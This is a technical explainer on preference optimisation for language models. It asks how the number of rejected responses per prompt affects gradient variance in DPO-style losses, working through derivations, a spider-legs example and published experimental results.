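# How many rejected responses per prompt? Gradient variance and diminishing returns in preference optimisation

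## Training on one rejected response and on many

Preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a language model on comparisons, raising the probability of a better response to a prompt relative to a worse one. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of one preferred and one rejected response to the same prompt.

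Developers still use DPO in that form. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes through DPO between imitation training and reinforcement learning, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports using 150,000 pairs for its DPO stage. But many pipelines produce more than two responses per prompt and then discard all but two. The public dataset UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, scored by GPT-4. Its pairwise version keeps the top-scoring response and one of the other three at random, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains. It isn't obvious how much is lost by leaving out the other two rejected responses.

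### One prompt, five answers

The prompt "How many legs does a spider have?" might have one good answer, "Eight", and four bad ones: "Six", "Ten", "Four" and "Twelve". The good answer is the *positive* and the bad ones are *negatives*. K is the number of negatives set against one positive, so here it can be anything from 1 to 4. *Group size* counts every response used for the prompt, so it is 5 when K is 4. The difference between group size and K is larger when there are several positives. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a group size of 16, with eight positives and eight negatives, so K is 8 for each positive.

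Preference training needs a way to sort responses into positives and negatives. In the original DPO recipe, the model generates two completions and a person picks the better one. A reward model, a network that scores responses by quality, can replace the person. Leng and colleagues use the highest-scoring responses to a prompt as positives and the lowest-scoring as negatives. For mathematics they check the final answer instead, so the number of positives and negatives varies by prompt. Instella's pairs need no judge, because a 32-billion-parameter model generates the positive and a far weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model generates the negative.

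For safety training, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with refusals that the model produced under a special instruction, and adopted the model's refusals as positives. Extra negatives are easier to obtain in recommendation. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a user's history, takes the title of the item the user preferred as the positive, and draws negatives at random from the other items. Each additional negative requires no writing or judging, only the computation to train on it.

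### The policy and the reference model

The model being trained is the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. It assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). These products can be tiny, so people work with their natural logarithms instead. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.8 each have a product of about 2 in 10 billion, whose logarithm is about −22.3.

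The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before preference training. DPO looks only at how far the policy has moved from it. Suppose that partway through training the five answers stand as follows, with the leftover probability on responses outside the example:

| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight" (positive) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
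| "Six" | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| "Ten" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| "Four" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| "Twelve" | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

The logarithm of the last column, times a constant $\beta$, is the quantity that every loss below uses:

$$u(y)=\beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues call $u(y)$ the implicit reward and derive it from the older goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise a reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The policy that best meets this goal has a known formula, and solving it for the reward gives $u(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number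 to a value between 0 and 1. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and there is no need to train a separate reward model.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

What is left is a loss on one positive $y^+$ and one negative $y^-$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\big(u(y^+)-u(y^-)\big)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb E$ means the average over the training data. To see what a training step does, write $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the *score gradient* of a response, the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. Then

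$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\left[\sigma\big(u(y^-)-u(y^+)\big)\,\big(s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big)\right]$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so each step moves along $s(y^+)$ and away from $s(y^-)$. The factor in front is a weight equal to the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the negative would beat the positive. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every $u$ is zero and the weight is 0.5. In the example, with $\beta=1$ to keep the arithmetic simple, the weight for "Eight" against "Six" is 0.5/(1.5+0.5) = 0.25. If the policy had moved the wrong way, the weight would be above 0.5. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate.

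The values of $\beta$ used in practice vary widely. Index SLM uses 0.1 and Instella uses 5.0. Leng and colleagues, who divide each log-probability by the length of the response, tried values from 2 to 15.

### Four losses for many negatives

Let $P$ be the set of positives for a prompt and $N$ the set of negatives. Leng and colleagues write the main options in a common notation, which gives the following for each prompt.

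The **softmax loss** sets each positive against all the negatives at once:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}-\log\sigma\Big(u_i-\log\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}\Big)$$

Chen and colleagues derived the version with one positive from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The model builds a ranking from first place to last, picking each response from those remaining with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. Because the user's ordering of the rejected items is unknown, they add up the probabilities of all rankings that begin with the positive. The sum equals the probability of picking the positive first, which is $e^{u^+}$ divided by the total of these exponentials over all responses. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

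The **all-pairs loss** applies DPO to every pairing of a positive with a negative and averages:

$$\frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}-\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)$$

The **group-mean loss** averages first and compares afterwards, with $\bar u_P$ and $\bar u_N$ as the mean implicit rewards of the two sets:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\bar u_P-\bar u_N\right)$$

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, use this form with a single positive.

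The **set-level loss**, from Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, concerns the chance that a single pick from the whole group lands anywhere among the positives:

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{m\in P\cup N}e^{u_m}}$$

All four losses reduce to DPO when each set holds one response. In the softmax loss, the logarithm of a single exponential is $u^-$. The all-pairs loss has one pair to average, and the mean of one number is that number. In the set-level loss, the fraction becomes $e^{u^+}/(e^{u^+}+e^{u^-})$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{u^+}$ gives $\sigma(u^+-u^-)$.

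The softmax and set-level losses have the same formula when there is one positive and several negatives, so only three of the four losses are distinct in that case. These two differ only when there are several positives. The softmax loss then compares each positive separately with the negatives, whereas the set-level loss can fall because a single positive's score rises relative to the negatives, and it gives larger gradients to positives that already score higher.

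This table compares the losses on the spider example. The columns for single answers show the downward weight a training step puts on each negative's score gradient, and the last column shows the upward weight it puts on the score gradient of "Eight".

| Loss | Value | "Six" | "Ten" | "Four" | "Twelve" | "Eight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, "Six" as the only negative | 0.29 | 0.250 | – | – | – | 0.250 |
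| Softmax or set-level | 1.10 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.667 |
| All pairs | 0.40 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.325 |
| Group mean | 0.39 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.320 |

The group-mean loss pushes equally on every rejected response, while the softmax loss pushes hardest on those with a high implicit reward, meaning a high probability relative to the reference model. Chen and colleagues call these hard negatives and describe them as the ones the model is more likely to output, but that holds only when the reference model gives the mistakes roughly equal probabilities. "Six" is still the policy's most likely mistake, at 0.15, yet it gets half the push that "Ten" gets because its probability has already halved from its starting value.

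The losses also differ in the total weight they put on the gradient. At the first training step, when every $u$ is zero, the softmax weight is K/(K+1), which is 0.5 with one negative, 0.8 with four and 0.94 with fifteen. The all-pairs and group-mean weights start at 0.5 for any K. A softmax run with fifteen negatives therefore starts with almost twice the weight of a DPO run at the same learning rate. If a comparison doesn't account for this, an effect of step size can look like a benefit of the extra negatives.

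In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models that take images as input, and create each negative by pairing the preferred response with the wrong image. They use the same softmax loss, and its gradient is still a weighted sum of differences between score gradients.

### The link to policy gradients

The same difference also appears in reinforcement learning. A *policy gradient* is the gradient of the policy's average reward, and it equals the average of reward times score gradient over responses that the policy generates. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, attribute the method's main drawback, noisy updates, to the reward factor, which can vary widely between responses. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, some typical reward for the prompt, from each reward, which leaves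 the average gradient unchanged.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training models to reason, gets its baseline by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracting their mean reward. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this amounts to when an answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With $m$ right answers in a group of size $G$, the update is exactly

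$$\frac{\sqrt{m(G-m)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\right)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the mean score gradients of the right and wrong answers. If the model happened to produce the five spider answers, the factor would be $\sqrt{1\cdot 4}/5=0.4$, and the step would point exactly where the group-mean loss points. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) has a theorem to the same effect: GRPO and DPO gradients are built from the same pairwise differences and differ only in positive weights. (The K in that paper's "K-GRPO" is the group size, not the number of negatives.) Both results leave out clipping, a cap that GRPO puts on the size of its updates.

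An argument about averaging negatives therefore carries over from one method to the other, at least in part. One difference is that a DPO dataset can fix K in advance, while in GRPO the number of negatives is the number of wrong answers in the group. A group whose answers are all wrong or all right gives no update.

### Noise in a gradient

Each training step uses an *estimator*, a calculation that approximates the true average gradient from a small sample. For example, if a model has two parameters and a true gradient of (2, 0), the estimate might be (3, 1) half the time and (1, −1) the other half.

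*Bias* is the gap between the estimator's average and the true value. Here the average is (2, 0) and the bias is zero. If the average were (2.5, 0), the first parameter would have a bias of 0.5. *Variance* is the average squared distance between the estimate and its average. Both outcomes are at a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from the average, so the variance is 2.

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. The two coordinates here always deviate by the same amount in the same direction, so their covariance is 1, the same as each coordinate's variance. A covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates, with the variances on the diagonal. The sum of the diagonal, called the *trace*, is again 1 + 1 = 2. *BALTO* (2026), which analyses the gradients of single tokens, measures variance by this trace, which is the standard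 way to summarise the variance of a gradient with billions of coordinates as one number.

*Correlation* is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The covariance of two score gradients is the sum of the products of their deviations over all coordinates, and dividing it by the square root of the product of their variances gives the correlation. If the score gradients of a positive and a negative each have variance 4 and their covariance is 1, the correlation is 1/√(4·4) = 0.25. The score gradients of two negatives for the same prompt can also be correlated. For example, "Six" and "Ten" are both bare number words that answer the same question, so their score gradients probably have a nonzero correlation.

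Gradient noise comes partly from which prompts are in the batch and partly from which responses represent each prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) formalises this split with one covariance matrix between prompts and another within them. Extra negatives reduce only the part of the within-prompt noise that comes from the draw of the negative. In the spider example, DPO with a random negative pushes down "Six" on one draw and "Twelve" on another, while "Eight" remains the preferred response. Using all four negatives removes this variation but requires running the model on three more responses. The question is how much of the noise a second negative removes, and whether a fifth or a fifteenth still removes enough to justify the extra computation.

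## Why more negatives make the gradient less noisy, and why the benefit shrinks

Averaging several negatives cancels part of their noise, and a short calculation shows how much. The calculation is original, not taken from a published paper, but it needs only textbook rules for variances. Take one prompt, draw one positive at random from its good responses and K negatives at random from its bad ones, and compute

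$$\hat g_K = s(y^+)-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K s(y_j^-)$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the first training step under the group-mean and all-pairs losses. Suppose that the K + 1 draws are independent and that each score gradient has the same variance, $s^2$. (The symbol $s^2$ stands for a single number, while $s(y)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter.)

Write each negative's score gradient as its average plus a deviation $d_j$. The squared length of $d_1+\dots+d_K$ consists of K squares, which average $s^2$ each, and cross products such as $d_1\cdot d_2$, which average zero because the draws are independent. The sum therefore has variance $Ks^2$. Dividing a vector by K divides its variance by K², so the mean of the negatives has variance $s^2/K$. The positive is independent of the negatives, so its variance simply adds:

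$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_K)=s^2+\frac{s^2}{K}=s^2\left(1+\frac1K\right)$$

| K | Variance | Share of the possible reduction | Removed by one further negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s² | 0% | 0.5 s² |
| 2 | 1.5 s² | 50% | 0.167 s² |
| 4 | 1.25 s² | 75% | 0.05 s² |
| 8 | 1.125 s² | 87.5% | 0.014 s² |
| 16 | 1.0625 s² | 93.75% | 0.004 s² |
| no limit | s² | 100% | 0 |

A second negative removes a quarter of the variance that DPO has with one. A fifth negative removes 4% of what is left after four, and a fifteenth removes less than half a percent of what is left after fourteen. Even infinitely many negatives would only halve DPO's variance, because they don't reduce the noise from the positive. That noise arises because the dataset happens to contain one of several equally good answers, such as "Eight" or "Spiders have eight legs", which have different score gradients.

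More positives would also reduce that noise. With P positives and K negatives, the same steps give a variance of $s^2(1/P+1/K)$. For a group of sixteen responses, the variance is $1.07s^2$ with one positive and fifteen negatives, and $0.25s^2$ with eight of each, the split used in the GroupDPO experiments.

Adding negatives has diminishing returns even when the variances are unequal. If the positive has variance $a^2$ and each negative has variance $b^2$, the total is $a^2+b^2/K$. A prompt often has more possible wrong responses than right ones, so $b^2$ may be larger than $a^2$. If it is three times as large, going from one negative to four removes 56% of the variance, compared with 37.5% when the variances are equal, but the total still cannot fall below $a^2$.

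Independence is a stronger assumption, and correlation between the draws changes the result. In its analysis of DPO, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) assumes that the score gradients of the chosen and rejected responses have about the same length and are nearly at right angles. These assumptions are similar to equal variance and zero correlation, but they are equivalent only if the average score gradients are near zero.

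Counting pairs can overstate the gain, because pairs from the same group share answers. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging SFT and RL*, add a DPO-shaped loss to GRPO that compares right and wrong answers from the same group. They give its variance as about $2\beta^2\eta s^2/M$, where $\eta$ is the average squared weight and M is the number of pairs. This agrees with the first row of the table when there is one pair, but dividing by M treats the pairs as independent. They sample eight answers per prompt, so four right and four wrong answers make 16 pairs. With equal weights, dividing by M gives 0.125 s². The correct figure is s²(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5 s², four times as much.

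### What the negatives estimate

So far the negatives look like something to average for convenience. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, give a reason to want their average in the first place. They define a probability model over responses,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{u(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{u(y)}$$

where $\mu$ is a proposal distribution, meaning any source that can supply responses, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximum-likelihood training raises the log-probability of the positive, and the direction that does so is

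$$\nabla u(y^+)-\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\left[\nabla u(y)\right]$$

The subtracted term comes from $Z$. Raising the score of any response increases $Z$ in proportion to that response's probability, which lowers the probability of every other response. The term is an average over the model's own responses, and there are too many of these to add up, so training must estimate it from a sample. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that estimating it from the positive and $K$ draws from $\mu$ leads to the softmax loss, and that one draw gives DPO. On this reading, the negatives are a Monte Carlo sample, meaning a random sample used to estimate the average.

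There is a catch at the start of training. A policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of $s(y)$ over its own responses is exactly zero. If $\mu$ is the reference model, the subtracted term is therefore zero at the first step, and negatives drawn blindly from the model would add noise and nothing else. What makes them informative is the judge. Suppose a judge compares two responses from the policy and calls the better one the positive. The two score gradients still sum to zero on average, so the average for negatives is exactly the opposite of the average for positives. Half of the average difference $s(y^+)-s(y^-)$ then comes from the negative. (This argument, too, is original.)

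Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analysed the softmax loss as a way to fit language models without summing over the whole vocabulary. Their version corrects each score for how often the sampling distribution produces that response. They proved that with enough data it recovers the true distribution for any K of at least 1, provided the model can represent that distribution. Under these conditions, a small K makes the estimate noisier but does not lead to the wrong answer. Increasing K brings the error closer to that of maximum likelihood, with a gap of at most a constant divided by √K.

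Their experiments fit this. In simulations, the larger the dataset, the less K mattered. On a standard news-text corpus, raising K from 200 to 1,600 lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 113.8 to 110.6 for their small model and from 79.3 to 77.5 for the large one. An eightfold increase in negatives improved perplexity by 2 to 3%. The proof assumes that positives come from the true distribution and negatives from a known one. Preference data sorted by a judge doesn't meet these assumptions, so bias can still depend on K there. Gupta and colleagues have a separate theorem about that bias.

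### MC-PO

If the term to estimate is an average under $p$, the sample should come from $p$. Chen, Liu and colleagues built MC-PO (Monte-Carlo-based preference optimisation) on this idea. Each prompt has a fixed pool of rejected candidates, so the method generates no new text during training. At each step, it computes $e^{u}$ for the candidates under the current policy and picks a negative with probability proportional to $e^{u}$. It therefore picks a bad response more often as the policy comes to favour that response relative to the reference model. Chen, Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate of the subtracted term is unbiased if either the negatives or the positive comes from $p$, though sampling from a finite pool can only approximate sampling from $p$.

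They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt, always using the top-ranked response as the positive. In another setup, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated six responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter model picked the best. The baselines used one negative, drawn at random from the same pool. Another model then judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4's on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

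MC-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six comparisons with ten other methods. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 63.8% on Arena-Hard, against 33.7% and 60.3% for DPO. The gaps were larger with Mistral, where MC-PO scored 30.9% and 52.8% against 25.1% and 42.0% for DPO, but DPO's scores had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points across three random seeds. The gains were small for the Instruct model, possibly because its candidates all came from one model and resembled each other.

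Sampling in proportion to $e^u$ also did better than always taking the candidate with the highest weight, and always taking the lowest gave poor and erratic results. In another test, the researchers added a negative made by swapping two tokens in the positive. DPO trained on that negative alone had a win rate of 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.6% for DPO with random negatives and 29.0% for MC-PO.

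The most relevant experiment varied the number of negatives with Llama-3.1-8B on Nectar. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds, and the variance column is calculated from the formula above.

| Negatives | Predicted variance | Random, AlpacaEval 2 | Random, Arena-Hard | MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 | MC-PO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s² | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
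| 2 | 1.5 s² | 33.7 ± 0.5 | 61.5 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 0.6 | 64.5 ± 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.33 s² | 34.4 ± 0.6 | 61.2 ± 0.7 | 37.4 ± 0.1 | 66.2 ± 0.1 |

With random negatives, a one-third reduction in gradient variance came with a gain of at most about a point. With MC-PO's negatives, going from one to three brought gains of 1.6 and 2.4 points. The formula predicts the same noise reduction in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The choice of negatives seems to have mattered more. With random negatives, the spread between seeds fell from 2.5 points to about 0.5. That is the expected direction, but three seeds give a very rough estimate of spread, and the formula predicts a drop of only 13% in the gradient's standard deviation.

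Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried the simplest way to use every negative. They paired the positive with each of four rejected responses and ran ordinary DPO on all the pairs. Training took four times as long, and the model scored 34.2% and 59.6%, about the same as DPO with one random negative.

### Averaging on both sides: mDPO and mIPO

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a group of k preferred responses with a group of k rejected ones. Its multi-sample DPO (mDPO) is the group-mean loss. Multi-sample IPO (mIPO) uses the same group means in identity preference optimisation, a related method that penalises the squared distance between the margin $u(y^+)-u(y^-)$ and a fixed target.

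They start from the idea that some qualities belong to a set of responses and not to any single one. If the prompt asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a model that always answers 7 is doing badly. They therefore want to compute the loss at the true average of each group, but they have to estimate that average from only k samples.

The squared loss allows an exact correction for bias. The average of X² is the square of X's average plus the variance of X, so squaring a noisy margin overestimates the loss on average. Subtracting an estimate of the variance removes the excess, which makes mIPO's loss estimate unbiased. The logarithm and sigmoid in mDPO have no simple correction, so its estimate is biased, though the bias shrinks as k grows. In a simulation, the uncorrected estimator did worse than the corrected one with few samples and about as well with many.

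They also bound the variance of mIPO's loss estimate. With n positives and m negatives it is at most of order

$$V\,(V+\Delta^2),\qquad V=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_q^2$ are the variances of the implicit rewards in the two groups and $\Delta$ is the distance between the true margin and its target. For one positive and K negatives with equal variances, $V$ is $\sigma_p^2(1+1/K)$, the same expression as before. The bound concerns the loss and not its gradient, so it supports the gradient formula only by analogy. In mDPO and mIPO both groups grow together, which makes $V$ equal to $2\sigma_p^2/k$ and lets it go all the way to zero.

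The multi-sample versions did clearly better on group qualities. Llama 3 8B trained with mIPO gave more uniform random numbers than the IPO version on 95% of test prompts, and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. For stories, the distance from an even mix of genres was 0.170 for DPO, 0.126 for mDPO with three responses per group and 0.142 with five. For mIPO, it fell from 0.125 with one response to 0.094 with three and 0.050 with five.

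A further experiment tested ordinary answer quality, using positives from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and negatives from the 8-billion-parameter one. Nobody checked which responses were actually better. Win rates rose with k up to five, except that mIPO's fell at five. GPT-4o then relabelled a fifth of the data by comparing the groups directly. With these cleaner labels, two or three responses per group had no real advantage over one.

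This suggests that the extra responses helped mostly by correcting for wrong labels. The larger model's answer is sometimes worse than the smaller model's, but this happens less often when comparing the average quality of three answers from each. If lower gradient variance had been the main reason for the benefit, the benefit should have appeared with clean labels as well.

### Step size and unequal weights in the softmax loss

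The softmax loss contains the same difference of score gradients but also changes its length. Let $p_j$ be the Plackett-Luce probability, under the implicit rewards, that negative $j$ comes first. Let $W$ be the sum of the $p_j$ and $w_j=p_j/W$ the share of each negative. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta W\Big(s(y^+)-\sum_j w_j\,s(y_j^-)\Big)$$

With equal scores, as at the first training step, $W$ is K/(K+1) and the bracket is exactly $\hat g_K$. Multiplying a vector by $W$ multiplies its variance by $W^2$, and the variance of the softmax gradient (leaving out $\beta^2$) comes to

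$$\left(\frac{K}{K+1}\right)^2 s^2\left(1+\frac1K\right)=\frac{K}{K+1}\,s^2$$

In a softmax run, the raw gradient variance rises with K, from 0.5 s² with one negative to 0.8 s² with four and 0.94 s² with sixteen. The squared length of the average gradient grows faster, so noise relative to signal falls by the same factor as before. Anyone who plotted only the raw variance against K would wrongly conclude that extra negatives make training noisier.

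The larger weight also makes the first steps longer. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the learning rate by (K+1)/(2K), which is 0.625 for four negatives, would make them as long as they are with one negative. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, so a constant factor mostly cancels.

The factor doesn't stay constant, though. Suppose training has gone far enough that the positive has four times the $e^u$ of every negative. $W$ has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.2 with one negative, but only from 0.94 to 0.8 with sixteen. Updates therefore stay large for longer with more negatives, whichever optimiser the run uses. A fair comparison needs a separate search for the best learning rate at each K, and probably for the best $\beta$ too.

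Once the scores differ, the weights do too, and some negatives hardly count. With fixed weights $w_j$ that sum to 1, the variance of the weighted mean is $s^2\sum_j w_j^2$ instead of $s^2/K$. So the effective number of negatives is

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Four negatives with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 are equivalent to 1/(0.49 + 0.03) ≈ 1.9 equally weighted negatives. The difference has a variance of 1.52 s², slightly higher than with two equally weighted negatives.

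In the spider example, with $\beta=1$, the softmax loss gives "Ten" and "Four" twice the weight of "Six" and "Twelve", so there are 3.6 effective negatives out of 4. The weights depend on $e^{u}$, and $u$ is proportional to $\beta$, so the same probabilities give 4.0 effective negatives at $\beta=0.1$ and only 2.1 at $\beta=5$. The group-mean loss has 4 effective negatives at any $\beta$.

A low effective number of negatives isn't necessarily a fault. In the Monte Carlo reading, the weights correct for drawing negatives from $\mu$ when we need an average under $p$. Equal weights would give a less noisy estimate, but of a different average.

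### How much one choice reveals

The factor 1 + 1/K also appears outside gradient steps, in how much one can learn from seeing which of K + 1 responses a judge prefers. *Fisher information* measures how much one observation narrows down the unknown parameters. With many observations, the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have is the inverse of their total information.

Suppose that the judge follows the Plackett-Luce model and that a response's reward is the product of a parameter and a feature of the response. The information in one choice is then the variance of the feature across the K + 1 responses, with each response weighted by its probability of winning. If all rewards are equal, this is the average squared distance of K + 1 values from their own mean. For independent features, that average falls short of the true variance by a factor of K/(K+1), because the mean of a sample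 lies closer to its members than the true mean does. (This is why statisticians divide by n − 1 when they estimate a variance.)

One choice among K + 1 responses thus carries K/(K+1) of the information in a choice among infinitely many. If the latter counts as one unit, a thousand choices carry 500 units with one negative each, 800 with four, and approach 1,000 as the number of negatives grows. The variance of the best estimate is the inverse of the information, so it is again proportional to 1 + 1/K. This derivation is also original, but the factor has published precedents.

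Noise-contrastive estimation fits a model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) recall in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that if the noise has the same distribution as the data, with ν noise samples (the negatives) per data point, the squared error is 1 + 1/ν times the theoretical minimum. They find that such noise is not the best choice, and that when noise samples are plentiful, the noise should favour points with large score gradients. Well-chosen negatives can therefore bring the error below 1 + 1/ν times the minimum, though not below the minimum itself.

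Epidemiologists have used the same arithmetic for decades. A case-control study compares each patient with one or more healthy controls, and the rule of thumb is that using more than four controls per patient adds little. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* puts the advantage of five controls over four at only 4%, which matches the ratio of 1.25 to 1.2.

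Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, show where the rule fails. Genetic studies test millions of markers, so they need extremely strong evidence for each. In their example, a study has a 65% chance of detecting a real effect with four controls per patient and an 84% chance with fifty. The reduction in noise is as small as the formula predicts, but it matters a lot when the threshold for evidence is so strict. Training a language model has no obvious threshold of this kind.

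### What bandit theory adds

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) examines whether larger comparisons help a learner find a nearly best item among n. In each round the learner picks k items and sees only the winner. Saha and Gopalan proved that in the worst case the number of rounds needed is of the same order for every k as for pairs. A larger k puts more candidates in each comparison, but each comparison still reveals only one winner, and the two effects cancel out. This agrees with the Fisher calculation, because a gain of at most a factor of two wouldn't change the order.

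Using more of the ranking does help. If the learner is given the top m items in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m. The Fisher calculation gives a similar result. Under the same assumptions, a full ranking of five responses is equivalent to a choice among five, then among the remaining four, and so on. This provides 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 ≈ 2.7 units, compared with 0.8 for the winner alone. The softmax loss ignores the order of the negatives, so it leaves most of this information unused when a dataset has reliable rankings.

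The worst case is when the items are almost equally good. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), Saha and Gopalan found that larger sets can help a great deal in easier cases. Their bound contains the factor $\Theta/k$, where $\Theta$ is the sum of the k largest item weights and the best item has weight 1. If every other item has weight 0.01, this factor falls from 0.505 for pairs to 0.109 for sets of ten, a more than fourfold reduction. If every other item has weight 0.99, it falls only from 0.995 to 0.991.

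So the limit of two on the benefit of extra negatives applies to responses of similar quality. It may be worth including more negatives when they are plainly worse than the positive, since a single win rules out many of them at once. The comparison with preference training is loose, though, because a bandit learner doesn't know the best item and chooses each comparison based on earlier ones, while a DPO dataset comes with the positive response already labelled.

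### No direct measurement

The argument so far is theoretical. No published experiment appears to have measured the variance of a preference-optimisation gradient while changing only the number of negatives. Zhu and colleagues plot gradient norms over training and find them much steadier with their method than with GRPO, but their method differs from GRPO in several ways and the plot doesn't vary K.

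The closest measurement is in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which recorded gradient statistics for each example during one epoch of ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. The variance of the gradient norm was about three times as high for difficult prompts as for easy ones, and up to twice as high for difficult pairs as for easy pairs. Examples that were difficult in both ways had 5.4 times the variance of those that were easy in both. The norm is the length of the gradient, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the formula. Still, they suggest the choice of prompts can change the noise by more than the factor of two that unlimited negatives could provide.

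A researcher could measure the effect of K itself without a training run. They could freeze a model partway through training, draw many sets of negatives for the same prompts, and compute the gradient for each set at K = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then divide each gradient by the total weight $W$ and take the variance. Redrawing the positives as well would show how much of the noise comes from them.

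## How correlation between positive and negative gradients changes the result

The factor 1 + 1/K comes from treating the K + 1 score gradients in a group as independent. But responses to the same prompt often share a format, a vocabulary or a line of reasoning, so their score gradients may be correlated. Let c be the correlation between the positive gradient and any negative gradient, and r the correlation between any two negative gradients. Every score gradient still has variance $s^2$.

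The squared length of $d_1+\dots+d_K$ contains K squares, which average $s^2$ each, and K(K − 1) cross products, which now average $rs^2$ instead of zero. Dividing by K² gives the mean of the negatives a variance of $s^2(1+(K-1)r)/K$. The positive also has covariance $cs^2$ with each negative, and therefore with their mean. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

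$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_K)=s^2\left[1+\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}-2c\right]=s^2\left[(1+r-2c)+\frac{1-r}{K}\right]$$

Extra negatives shrink only the last term. The effect of c doesn't depend on the number of negatives, while r moves noise from the part that extra negatives reduce to the part that they don't. The table gives the variance in multiples of $s^2$. Its last column is the share of the K = 1 variance that unlimited negatives would remove.

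| Situation | r | c | K = 1 | K = 4 | No limit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent responses | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 50% |
| All responses share a part | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 50% |
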